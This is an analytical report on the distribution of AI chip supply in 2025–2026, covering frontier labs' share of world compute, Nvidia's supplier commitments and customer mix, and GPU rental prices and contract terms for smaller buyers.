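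Meta also has to divide its own chips between its lab and the recommendation systems that support more than $200 billion a year in advertising. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI assumes that the lab got about half of Meta's working chips, with a range from a third to four fifths, but calls this "pretty rough".

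Although Meta owned a tenth of the world's AI compute, it also began signing large cloud contracts in late 2025 to rent more from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Probably little of that rented capacity was running by December.

SpaceX, by contrast, has rented many of its chips to rival labs. It had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its Memphis-area campuses by mid-2026, of which roughly 1.1 million remained for its own lab after it rented chips to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October, which takes away about another 280,000 H100-equivalents. These deals count against the landlord view, which predicts that owners keep their chips for their own labs whenever chips are scarce. SpaceX may have decided that the rent was worth more than the extra compute.

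### Growth during 2026

Nobody has published comparable 2026 totals for all five labs, but Anthropic's spending on compute is growing quickly. Forlini reports from Anthropic's securities filing that its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of Anthropic's recent increase comes from higher prices for short-term capacity, so its supply of chips has probably grown more slowly than its spending.

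The commitments in Anthropic's filing are in dollars, which makes them hard to compare with a fleet of chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes an amended version of 10 November, in which the company reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Before any further deals, $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, almost 80% more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter pace.

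If a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion to $13 billion a year, as in the cost model described earlier, $70.7 billion would pay for about five to eight gigawatts. The real amount is probably lower, since suppliers add a profit and some of the money buys other things. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each reach five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026.

A few announcements do give capacity figures. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which fits well with the roughly 820,000 chips implied by Epoch AI's estimate for December. It expected Amazon to supply nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year, under an agreement for up to five gigawatts. Anthropic (2026) also expects several gigawatts of Google TPU capacity to start coming online in 2027.

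Broadcom, which helps make the TPU, says that it and its financial partners will enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Twenty gigawatts of IT power would support about 24 million H100-equivalents if it were all used for Nvidia's GB200s, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Most of this capacity is still only planned, and the first block of finance, which Broadcom closed in June, was for one gigawatt.

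World supply is growing quickly too. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

### How long the labs' share can keep rising

A lab can quadruple its compute every year while the world's supply only triples, but not for long. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they had 20%. Their share then grows by a third each year:

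share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

| End of year | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% |
| 2027 | 36% |
| 2028 | 47% |
| 2029 | 63% |
| 2030 | 84% |

The share would double from 20% to 40% in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)) and reach 80% after 4.8 years. It would pass 100% in the sixth year, so one of the two growth rates has to change before then. If all five labs grew at this pace from a starting share of 38%, they would reach 80% in about two and a half years.

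The growth rates are the weak part of this calculation. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed from sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock settled at 2.5-fold annual growth and the two labs kept quadrupling, their share would double in a year and a half.

The labs' growth may slow as well. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches twelve gigawatts at the end of that year, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. Because chips are improving, compute would grow faster, at perhaps 3.3-fold a year. With the world's stock of compute tripling each year, the two labs' share would take more than six years to double.

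Several things could stop the rise well before 80%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and have profitable uses for it outside their labs. Other customers hold long contracts, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to wait for the contracts to end or pay those customers to give up their chips. Anthropic made a similar deal when it rented the Colossus 1 site, which SpaceXAI had been using. The labs' revenue also needs to keep pace with their bills.

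Even if the labs overcome these obstacles, their compute cannot grow faster than chip production indefinitely. Companies were on course to spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and this consumed most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the labs use nearly all the compute there is, quadrupling it each year would require total spending to more than double each year, even with cheaper chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

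AI would keep progressing if compute grew more slowly. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models on the compute they already had. But a lab's large orders would affect other buyers more. A lab can expand mainly by taking new chips while production is growing fast, but if it wants to keep its pace when production slows, it has to take chips that another buyer would have had.

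## Whether advance orders leave too few chips for others

Companies sell much of the world's AI chip output before it is made. A large early order can leave later buyers with nothing, or it can give a supplier the confidence to build a production line it otherwise would not. Customers place advance orders for finished chips with sellers such as Nvidia, and those sellers place their own advance orders for the memory, packaging and factory time needed to make the chips.

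### How companies book chips that do not exist yet

For an Nvidia chip, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Nvidia estimates how many chips it will sell over the next few years, partly from its customers' forecasts.
2. It signs long-term contracts with memory makers and other suppliers, who can then buy materials and expand production.
3. Customers send Nvidia purchase orders for finished systems.
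4. Nvidia places firm orders for the parts.
5. The suppliers make the parts, and manufacturers assemble the servers.
6. Nvidia ships the systems, in theory to whoever ordered first and has a building ready.

Nvidia (2026) says in its August filing for the quarter to July that it can sometimes cancel, postpone or change the early contracts until it places firm orders, though this may cost it money.

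Nvidia's contracts with suppliers limit how many chips it can make, and its customers' orders determine who gets them. Suppose Nvidia books enough memory for a million chips in 2028 and customers have so far ordered 600,000. A start-up can still order some of the other 400,000. If Nvidia had booked memory for only 600,000, none would be left for the start-up. Nvidia's large commitments to its suppliers therefore help customers who order late, though they may hurt a company that designs a competing chip and needs the same memory.

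### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

A supply commitment is a promise to buy parts or production capacity before they exist. Nvidia's commitments came to $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, and nearly all of it was payable by January 2027. The total reached $279 billion by July 2026. By October it was $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's results.

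Part of the increase reflects Nvidia's growth. One way to adjust for this is to divide the commitments by Nvidia's cost of revenue, which is what it spent to produce the goods it sold that quarter.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue in the quarter | Quarters covered at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
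| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

In one year, Nvidia went from booking about ten months of supply to more than three years, based on the pace at each date. Most of the increase came in the quarter between April and July 2026.

Under the payment schedule in its August filing, Nvidia owed $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year and $88 billion in the year to January 2029, with $12 billion after that. Some newer agreements last longer. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

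Three years of supply at today's pace is much less than three years of supply for a company growing this fast. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028:

- Revenue in fiscal 2027, including the forecast for the last quarter: 178 + 116 + 130 ≈ $424 billion
- Revenue in fiscal 2028: $424 billion × 1.75 ≈ $741 billion
- Cost of producing it, at the 71% to 72% gross margin Nvidia expects next quarter: about $211 billion

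The $87 billion due that year under the July contracts would cover about 41% of this cost. This percentage is rough, because Nvidia has signed more contracts since and often pays for parts months before it sells the finished product. But in July Nvidia still had to arrange much of the supply for its planned growth.

The contracts behind the July figure are mainly long-term memory agreements with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap. Long-term memory contracts also account for most of the rise to $390 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-prepared digest of the company's filings.

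Nvidia is spreading its bookings to less familiar parts of the supply chain as well. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers. They cover four things:

- substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine
- advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit
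- testing of finished chips
- optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between machines

The extra supply should arrive in 2027 and 2028. In November Nvidia reached agreements with two more substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to expand production at existing factories.

### What remains for other chip designers

Memory makers had sold their output well ahead even before most of these contracts were signed. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that it had buyers for all the memory it would make in 2026. In December 2025, Micron said it had agreed on prices and quantities for its entire 2026 supply of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's chips rather than electricity. All three companies benefit when customers believe supply is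 tight. Nvidia's willingness to commit hundreds of billions of dollars is stronger evidence, because Nvidia loses money if the shortage is not real.

These bookings leave fewer parts for other companies if they reserve existing output rather than pay for new production. For example, if a factory makes 100 units of memory a month and Nvidia reserves 50 of them, other customers have to share the remaining 50. If Nvidia's contract instead pays for a new line that makes another 50, they can still buy the original 100. The substrate agreements clearly add capacity. Nvidia does not disclose how much of its memory spending pays for new production. A new memory factory takes years to build, so in the short run much of that spending probably goes to existing output.

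High memory and system prices have already slowed sales of consumer PCs, according to Nvidia's August filing. PC buyers were outbid for memory, which AI companies also need, without any supplier having to refuse them. It is unclear how much of the price rise comes from Nvidia rather than from other companies building data centres.

The effect on Nvidia's rivals in AI chips is harder to judge. In autumn 2025 AMD had $12.2 billion of comparable purchase obligations, about a quarter of Nvidia's. If memory makers give priority to the largest and longest contracts, AMD and smaller chip designers could have to wait, and buyers would then find few alternatives to Nvidia on sale. But AMD's smaller commitments may only reflect its smaller sales. Broadcom ships large numbers of TPUs for Google, which also need high-bandwidth memory and packaging, so Nvidia's bookings have not kept out a rival of Google's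 size. There is much less evidence about whether a chip start-up that needs a few thousand units can get supply.

Huang's argument that memory makers will build factories for a guaranteed buyer seems right about total supply. But the new capacity is reserved for Nvidia from the start, so other chip designers gain only if Nvidia would otherwise have competed with them for the existing capacity.

### How the labs book supply for themselves

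The frontier labs have found ways to avoid Nvidia's queue, mainly by using chips designed by other companies. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Two months later Broadcom, which helps make them, named Anthropic as the customer behind orders worth $21 billion. Anthropic also relies on Amazon's Trainium chips.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a plan with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of chips of its own design, with the first due in the second half of 2026 and the rest by the end of 2029. OpenAI has also ordered chips from AMD, in a deal that gives it warrants to buy AMD's shares.

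These plans have since grown, but most of the hardware is still to come. By autumn 2026, Broadcom's partners had financed only one gigawatt of the more than 20 that Broadcom plans for the two labs.

A small developer would find it hard to copy this, for reasons that may have nothing to do with favouritism. Suppose designing a chip costs $500 million. Alder, the large hypothetical developer, orders a million chips, which adds $500 to the cost of each. Birch, the small one, needs 5,000, so the design would add $100,000 to the cost of each. Birch would be better off buying from Nvidia even if Broadcom would accept its order. Alder would have privileged access if Broadcom would refuse Birch even when Birch offered to pay the full design cost. No public case shows whether Broadcom would do so, because hardly any small developer would want to pay that much.

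Labs that use custom chips face the shortage too. TSMC makes TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's chips, and all of them need high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies. A lab that switches from Nvidia to a custom chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and waiting behind its other customers, but it still depends on a supplier to secure memory and packaging. Anthropic relies on Google, Amazon and Broadcom for both.

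In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent directly with the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The two companies aimed to supply up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts many chips. Tom's Hardware put that amount at up to 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the general type of memory that includes the high-bandwidth kind. If carried out in full, the plan would have been the industry's largest advance reservation of a component. But a letter of intent does not usually oblige anyone to buy, and the announcement gave no price. Nvidia's contracts with the same companies include a payment schedule, so Nvidia seems likely to come first if the memory makers ever have to choose between customers.

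Anthropic appears to rent most of the Nvidia chips it uses from cloud companies, which order them from Nvidia, as the landlord view would predict. According to the results announcement reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Anthropic's access to the newest chips has grown "through cloud providers". Unlike an ordinary tenant, Anthropic is also working with Nvidia on future chip designs so that they suit its models. This gives Anthropic some influence over what everyone will be able to buy, although other large customers may have it too.

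### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's data-centre sales to buyers other than hyperscalers are growing quickly. If a handful of giants had locked those buyers out, these sales should be shrinking or growing slowly. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold them $47.5 billion of data-centre products, up 195% from a year earlier, and sold hyperscalers $60.1 billion. Total data-centre sales rose 110%, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%.

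That comparison overstates the other buyers' gains because it starts from an unusually weak quarter for them. Their figures over a longer period are steadier. The October 2025 split below is calculated from the growth rates, and figures for January 2026 are missing.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other data-centre buyers | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 43% |
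| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | about $35.1 billion | about $16.1 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Apart from the dip in late 2025, buyers other than the hyperscalers have accounted for between 41% and 45% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, while those sales have nearly tripled. In the latest quarter, these buyers' purchases grew by 18%, compared with 23% for the hyperscalers.

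Just as Nvidia (2025) was announcing that "cloud GPUs are sold out", the hyperscalers' purchases jumped by nearly half in a quarter and everyone else's fell slightly. Nvidia may have been serving large customers first. It is also possible that the hyperscalers' new buildings happened to be ready that autumn, or that smaller buyers were waiting for the next product. One quarter is too little to tell, but it is the part of Nvidia's sales record that best fits the lock-up view.

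Even a steady 44% is weak evidence that start-ups and universities can get chips, because the group includes neoclouds that rent chips to hyperscalers and labs. A chip that CoreWeave buys and Microsoft rents, for example, counts as a sale outside the hyperscalers. Nvidia acknowledges that part of the group's growth in the July quarter came from "hyperscalers utilizing AI clouds".

Nobody publishes how much of the $47.5 billion goes this way. Suppose neoclouds bought half of it and rented two thirds of those chips to hyperscalers and frontier labs:

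- $47.5 billion × 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ $15.8 billion used by hyperscalers and labs
- $47.5 billion − $15.8 billion = $31.7 billion left for everyone else, or about 29% of the total

The opposite error also occurs, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent some of their chips to small companies, and these chips count as hyperscaler sales. Without knowing who rents from whom, it is impossible to tell from Nvidia's sales who ends up using the chips.

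Nvidia can also move companies between categories. During the July quarter it moved one company, which it did not name, into the hyperscale group because the company's business had changed, and it adjusted the earlier figures to match. A newcomer that grows very large can therefore drop out of the group used to track how newcomers are doing.

Huang said in August that newcomers were doing very well. In a statement from Nvidia (2026), he said that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, but that several frontier labs were now growing at once, alongside many new start-ups. The statement is good evidence that demand has spread among the leading labs, but weaker evidence about the start-ups, because Huang gave no figures for them.

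### How concentrated the orders are

Companies have to disclose any customer that provides at least a tenth of their revenue. Nvidia had one such customer in the July quarter, at 16%, compared with two in the same quarter of 2025, at 23% and 16%. The market appears to be opening up.

However, these are direct customers, and many only build or distribute servers. Over the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers made up 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, but only one passed 10% in the second quarter. One of them must therefore have gone from about a fifth of Nvidia's sales to less than a tenth within three months. Sales to customers based in Taiwan, where many server manufacturers are, rose from $12 billion to $27 billion over the same period, while sales to American customers fell a little. Some large American buyers probably began ordering through manufacturers instead of directly,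 and they may have received just as many chips as before.

A better measure would be the share of chips going to each final user. Nvidia knows at least part of this because it plans shipments around its customers' buildings, but it does not publish the figures. It says that its indirect customers include cloud providers, AI model makers, companies and public bodies, and that its sales are concentrated among a limited number of direct and indirect customers.

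### Refusals and delays

Nvidia says it faces "certain supply constraints", but it does not publish the orders it turns down or how long each customer waits. Reports of start-ups struggling to get chips are mostly about cloud companies that limit or bundle what they rent out, and these companies may be as short of chips as their customers.

In its August filing, Nvidia instead says that AI clouds and model makers can't get nearly as much compute as they want because they lack long-term infrastructure contracts and the credit to borrow cheaply. It expects its large cloud customers to find their own land, power and buildings. Nvidia ships to customers whose buildings are ready, so weak credit can delay a company's chips even if Nvidia never lowers its place in the queue. This explanation suits Nvidia because it puts the blame on lenders and builders. It is also consistent with Nvidia's decision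 to spend its own money helping customers get sites, which would make little sense if they lacked only chips.

Early deliveries of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, give limited evidence of which customers come first. The system brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October, nearly a fifth of data-centre sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The first racks were running at three hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and two neoclouds (CoreWeave and Nebius), with SpaceX's AI business due to follow soon. No start-up, university or ordinary company was among the first five. All five rent out chips, so smaller customers could in principle use the new system from the start, but the clouds' largest tenants may well have reserved it. Kerravala reports that the hyperscalers had the system working in about a month,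 half the time they needed for the previous generation, which gives a supplier that wants to keep shipping products good reason to serve them first.

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment is in payment terms. Nvidia's customers took about 45 days on average to pay in the spring of 2026, and 60 days by July. Tunguz quotes Kress as explaining that Nvidia had allowed more time to pay on large agreements with "certain investment-grade customers", meaning companies that lenders consider very likely to repay. By October customers owed Nvidia $81 billion, or about 64 days of that quarter's sales ($81 billion ÷ $115.8 billion × 91 days), so the longer terms continued.

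On a $10 billion order, an extra 60 days to pay saves the buyer about $100 million, or 1% of the price, at an interest rate of 6%. A start-up without a credit rating would not get this extra time even if it ordered the same quantity. The longer terms are privileged access only if Nvidia would refuse them to a start-up that offered equal security. If Nvidia simply trusts companies with strong balance sheets more, it is behaving like any other lender. OpenAI doesn't seem to belong to the favoured group either, since Nvidia's guarantee of its leases in Ohio lasts until OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

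Early buyers may soon also have a price advantage. Nvidia said in August that its prices do not usually follow short-term changes in its costs. By November, Shilov reports, rising costs had led it to revise its pricing for the coming fiscal year. If Nvidia keeps to the prices it has already quoted, as Huang said it does, customers with older orders will pay less than new customers. Anyone with the money and a site could have ordered earlier, so this rewards planning more than status. But it also means that a company founded in 2026 will pay more than its established competitors for the same chip.

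Government restrictions have caused the best-documented exclusion of chip buyers. Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's best chips directly, however much they offer or however early they order. The United States has licensed Nvidia to sell small numbers of its older H200 chips to particular Chinese customers, but China's government has restricted those purchases. Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of what the licences allow, and these sales make up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

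## What smaller buyers can rent and at what price

Most start-ups rent chips from cloud companies instead of ordering them from Nvidia, and what they can get depends on how much capacity larger customers have already reserved. In early 2026, many could find nothing to rent for any length of time. By November, prices had begun to fall, at least for small clusters, and some sellers were looking for customers again.

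### The three parts of the rental market

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, divides the market by length of contract:

| Part | Length | Main customers | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | By the hour, up to three months | Anyone who needs chips briefly | The provider posts a price and seldom changes it |
| Mid-term | Three months to about three years | Start-ups, smaller labs and other companies | Buyer and seller negotiate in private |
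| Long-term offtake | Four or five years, usually five | Frontier labs, and hyperscalers that rent the chips on to them | Buyer and seller negotiate over a whole block |

A provider that rents out chips by the hour cuts its price when too many sit idle and raises it when all are in use and it expects them to stay that way. The price can stay flat for months while the last available chips are rented, so the share of chips in use is a better sign of a shortage than the price.

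Most rental spending goes through contracts. One-year contracts react fastest to a shortage, because ordinary companies compete for them with large buyers that need more chips than they reserved.

In a long-term offtake deal, a lab takes a block of 50 or 100 megawatts, sometimes more. That is enough power for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. A customer this large also has a say in the cluster's networking and storage.

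### How the labs' leases leave less for others

A 100-megawatt block holds enough chips for twelve start-ups that want 4,000 each, or for 750 research groups that want 64 each. A neocloud may prefer to rent the whole block to one lab, even if the smaller customers would pay the same total rent. One large sale takes less work than a dozen small ones and makes borrowing easier.

A neocloud typically borrows much of the money it spends on chips. If it has a five-year lease with a financially strong tenant, the rent can cover the loan until it is repaid. If it has a one-year lease, it must find a tenant four more times over the same period, at prices nobody can predict, and lenders charge for that risk. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the long lease and rents the chips on to a lab. The neocloud can then borrow on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue. A start-up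 would struggle to find a hyperscaler willing to do this for it.

Labs and hyperscalers can also raise money more easily than start-ups. As a result, nearly all new chip capacity went into five-year contracts for most of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Almost no contracts under three years were signed, so their prices became unreliable.

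Smaller companies can normally rent a lab's older chips when its lease ends. In early 2026, however, labs were renewing their leases on H100s and H200s. SemiAnalysis knew of H100 contracts that customers had renewed at the same rate they signed two or three years earlier, and some they had extended for four years. Most providers said they had no chips of that generation coming off contract. The labs were also renting in the mid-term market until their new sites opened, so they were competing with start-ups for the little capacity that remained.

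Higher server prices also contributed to the shortage. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had gone up. Some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them.

Sellers need not favour labs for this to happen. If a start-up could convince a lender that it would pay rent on 48,000 chips for five years, a neocloud would probably rent to it just as readily. But very few start-ups can do that, and those that only want 4,000 chips for a year need sellers to hold back some capacity for shorter contracts, which sellers had little reason to do for most of 2026.

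### The shortage of early 2026

SemiAnalysis measures the middle of the market with a price index of one-year H100 contracts. Each month it surveys more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the prices, and reports the remaining range. It then checks this range against transaction data and deals it has arranged. The survey includes privately negotiated prices, which public listings miss. SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data and helps labs find chips, so it benefits from interest in this market.

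The history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the 2026 increase in context. All prices are per chip-hour.

| Period | One-year H100 contract | Midpoint | Hourly H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $3.90 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | Sold out |
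| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | Sold out |

H100 rents rose by 38% in five months, returning to their spring 2024 level. That is unusual for an ageing chip, and many observers had expected rents to keep falling as the much faster Blackwell chips arrived.

Availability was a bigger problem than price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented out single servers, which usually hold eight chips. On AWS, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spare B200s, another Blackwell chip.

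If a provider's minimum order is more than one server, small customers can't rent from it, whatever price they offer per chip. This is closer to a refusal than anything else in the price data. Small buyers can meet the minimum by ordering together, as the members of Amp's pool do.

SemiAnalysis also publishes a broader hourly composite for the H100, which did not show the squeeze. The composite gives more weight to hyperscalers' prices than to those of neoclouds and marketplaces. It went from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by more than a third.

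Customers also had to pay a large part of the rent in advance, typically 25% on one-year contracts. For 4,000 H100s at the March price, that works out as follows:

- 4,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.35 ≈ $82 million for the year
- $82 million × 25% ≈ $21 million before the first chip is available

Some start-ups tried to protect themselves by signing contracts longer than four years. Suppliers had rarely asked for large advances on contracts that long, but they now wanted more than 20% of the contract's value upfront. On a four-year contract, 20% is almost ten months' rent, or about $66 million for the start-up with 4,000 chips at the same hourly price.

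Such deposits are a normal safeguard for the supplier, but a start-up must raise the money for them well before the chips bring in any revenue. The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* describes start-ups raising money for this kind of infrastructure, including the company behind the AI assistant Instinct, which was in talks to raise $1 billion.

### The price gap at SpaceX

SpaceX is the clearest example of a supplier charging small customers more than large ones. Until November 2026, it charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell chip in a small cluster, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), which relays a SemiAnalysis client report. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. SpaceX then cut the small-cluster price to the same range.

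For a start-up with 4,000 chips, the old gap would have cost:

- $15.25 − $11.00 = $4.25 per chip-hour, using the midpoints
- 4,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $4.25 ≈ $149 million a year

The start-up's yearly bill would have been $534 million instead of $385 million, or 39% more for the same chips. Because both prices are ranges, the gap could be from $105 million to $193 million.

The large-customer price looks about right for Google. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month. Across the 110,000 chips in its contract, that is about $11.50 per chip-hour. Anthropic's rate is less certain. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, uses $3,800 per chip per month, or about $5.20 an hour. But that would be an average that includes older chips, and Anthropic made its first deal with SpaceX in May, when rents were much lower.

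The price gap could have come from the size of the order, the type of contract or the date of signing. SpaceX's small-cluster price was a spot price for immediate use. Google's contract runs until June 2029. Anthropic's commitment is shorter because either side can end some of its leases on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A long contract therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

Timing explains much of the gap between small customers' prices and Google's. Ornn, a company that tracks actual rental deals, recorded a 24% fall in the price of the B300 between mid-October and 24 November, from about $14.30 an hour to $10.87. The midpoint of SpaceX's price range for small clusters fell by 28%. Small customers seem to have been paying roughly the market rate, while Google had agreed its price earlier, so the gap closed when the market rate fell.

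*SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) repeats a Chinese news report that calls the extra charge a scarcity premium. That seems right, because small customers did not suddenly become cheaper to serve in November. The charge also reflected privileged access if SpaceX would have refused a small customer the terms it gave Google, a contract to 2029 at about $11.50. Neither company has published anything that settles this. SpaceX and Anthropic had not confirmed the price cut by 27 November, though Musk then publicly explained why small clusters were getting cheaper.

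Owners of chips have a much bigger price advantage over both groups of renters. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of GB200 chips costs a large owner $8.5 billion to $13 billion a year:

- $8.5 billion ÷ 478,000 chips ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.03 per chip-hour
- $13 billion ÷ 478,000 chips ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $3.10 per chip-hour

A customer paying $11 therefore pays roughly three and a half to five times what the chips cost a large owner to run. The comparison is rough, since servers have become more expensive and some chips always sit idle, but the difference between owning and renting is far larger than the difference between small and large renters. This supports the landlord view, although Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone, is also renting at another owner's price because it cannot expand its own supply fast enough.

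### How far prices fell in November

Rents fell in November after climbing steeply for most of the year. Tunguz reported that Ornn's price for a B200 more than doubled in six weeks in the spring. The price reached a record $6.11 on 30 May and then eased. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落* (2026) reports that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, doubted in June that the price would pass that record. The price had passed it by September.

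| Date in 2026 | Ornn's B200 price per hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| April | $4.95 |
| 30 May | $6.11 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| 8 November | about $9.95 |
| 24 November | $9.07 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

Even after the drop, a B200 still cost nearly four times as much as in March. The H200's price fell more than the B200's, by 16% from its November peak to $6.53. According to 华尔街见闻, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s also fell in November, by 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths.

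The decline was uneven. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% while the B300's fell another 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Price indices also differ widely. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that Ornn's B200 price rose 40% in the three months to early December, while SemiAnalysis' rose only 20%, to $6.62.

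EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual neocloud deals in mid-October, compared with $3.53 in a sample of advertisements. Because the measures differ this much, tracking one index over time is more informative than comparing two indexes.

Anthropic reportedly will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which adds to the supply of older chips. Nobody has explained why. SpaceX is already offering the chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price. Labs renewed their old leases in the spring but may now be starting to give them up. The H200s would serve twelve customers that want 4,000 each, if SpaceX is willing to divide them.

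It is unclear whether Anthropic will give up more capacity. IT之家 reports that Anthropic executives told analysts its arrangement with SpaceX would end by mid-2027, but Musk says Anthropic told him it will very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wants much more capacity.

Some start-ups also have chips to spare. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers. One is a well-known company that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026). Renters were already subletting parts of their clusters in the spring, when chips were almost impossible to find. If start-ups reserved more than they needed because they feared running short, they made the shortage worse for one another. Amp's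 estimate that independent labs leave 30% to 40% of their capacity idle is consistent with such over-reserving.

### Where the new supply comes from

The chips now coming onto the market have three main sources, according to 华尔街见闻:

- A programme that Nvidia runs with smaller clouds such as Firmus and GMI should bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short periods without lining up tenants first.
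- A new US export rule has freed about 300 megawatts that cloud companies had been renting to customers abroad.

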